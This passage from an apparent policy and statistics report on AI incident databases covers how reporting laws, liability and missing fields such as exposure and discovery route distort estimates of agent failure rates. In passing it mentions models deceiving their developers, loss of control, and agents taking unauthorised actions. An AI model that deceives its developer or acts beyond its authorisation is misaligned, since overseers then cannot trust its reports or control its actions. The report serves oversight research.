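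The thresholds are also high. In California, loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The Australian portal breach exposed aggregate statistics and injured no one, so it would probably not have qualified unless the model had also deceived its developer in this way.

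Adding mandatory reports to a voluntary database can change the share of events that are serious, even if agents stay the same. Suppose 1,000 events occur in a year and 20 are serious. If the press finds half of the serious ones and 5% of the rest, the database has 10 serious events out of 59, or 17%. If a new law then brings in all 20 serious events, that share rises to 20 out of 69, or 29%. Analysts should therefore mark the date when a law takes effect and keep mandatory and voluntary reports separate.

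A reporting duty has one clear statistical advantage because someone can list the companies it covers. If a covered company files nothing, it either had no qualifying incident, missed one or broke the law. An analyst can infer much less when a company with no duty to report files nothing. But a list of covered companies doesn't show how many agents they ran or how often.

Penalties and lawsuits can discourage full reports. McGregor (2026), the founder of AIID, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that an honest account of what went wrong could help people sue the company that wrote it. Wei and Heim write that few reporting systems succeed at both helping companies learn from failures and punishing them, because the two goals require opposite designs.

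McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, for which they already have reporting systems and political support. That may be the easiest place to start, but it would leave out failures without an attacker, which made up 34 of the 81 cases of realized harm in AIR's primary population. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define a wider range of events, including accidents and hazards, and seek a path to federal reporting.

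### The fields an estimate would need

Existing schemas mainly describe the event. *Why We Need to Know More* compares the fields of AIID and AIAAIC, which include dates, locations, sectors and the parties responsible. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a common set of reporting components that governments and developers could use to prevent gaps in the data. To estimate how common failures are, researchers also need information about how each report came about and about the cases in which nothing went wrong.

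| Field | Why an estimate needs it | What existing databases offer |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure, such as agents, users and runs | To turn a count into a rate | AIR has no such figures |
| Discovery route | To separate events that had different chances of becoming known | AIR records a broad route |
| Scanner, version and threshold | To correct for false alarms and missed cases | Not among AIR's core fields |
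| Clean results | To supply the systems without a failure | AIR and AIID contain only events and flaws |
| Number of duplicate reports, with sources | To measure overlap and count types seen only once | AIID groups reports, and AIR keeps its merging decisions |
| Shared identifiers | To match the same event or component across databases | AIR has permanent identifiers and optional links to CVE |
| Dates of the event, its discovery and its publication | To correct for delay | AIID has beginning and ending dates, and AIAAIC has a year |

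Recording how each incident was discovered is especially useful when one method finds nearly all incidents. Suppose a developer reviews all of its agents' logs for a month and finds 40 unauthorised actions, of which outsiders had reported 4, or 10%. An analyst could then estimate this developer's total for similar months by multiplying the number of outside reports by about ten, provided that the review missed little and that outsiders kept looking equally hard.

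Adding columns alone won't supply the information missing from databases that rely on news stories. AIR's compilers tried to record which tools each agent could use, but this is still unknown for all 487 records. For 390 records, the sources contain no information about how the safeguards performed. Someone with access to the logs would have to provide these details.

Exposure and clean results also don't fit on a form about one incident. Companies could report them in a short quarterly summary, even when nothing has happened. One company might report 200 agents, 60,000 runs, the scanner version, 188 clean scans, 12 flagged ones and 6 incidents. Its incident rate would be 0.1 per thousand runs. Another company with 60,000 runs and no incidents could rule out a rate above about 0.05 per thousand with 95% confidence, if the runs were independent and it would have noticed every incident.

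Long forms discourage volunteers, and the people who stop reporting may have the least secure agents. A database could ask every contributor for exposure, dates and how each incident was discovered, then request full details for a random tenth of incidents. If the chosen contributors replied, their detailed answers would be representative of all reported incidents, but not of unreported ones.

**Privacy and trade secrets.** Companies may not want competitors to know how much customers use their agents, but a range can be enough to estimate a rate. If a company with 6 incidents reports between 50,000 and 100,000 runs, its rate is between 0.06 and 0.12 per thousand. Publishing shared identifiers is riskier, since they can reveal a victim or point attackers to an unfixed flaw. Fully anonymous reports avoid this risk but make duplicates hard to recognise. Confidential reporting is a reasonable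 compromise, because the database's operators know who sent each report and can merge duplicates without publishing names.

Legal liability is probably the strongest objection, and adding new fields cannot remove it. But exposure figures and scans that found no problems carry less legal risk than a detailed account of a harm, and companies have a reason to share them. McGregor expects incident reporting to help companies show that their products are becoming safer. If incidents double while use triples, the incident rate has fallen, but a company can show this only by publishing both numbers.
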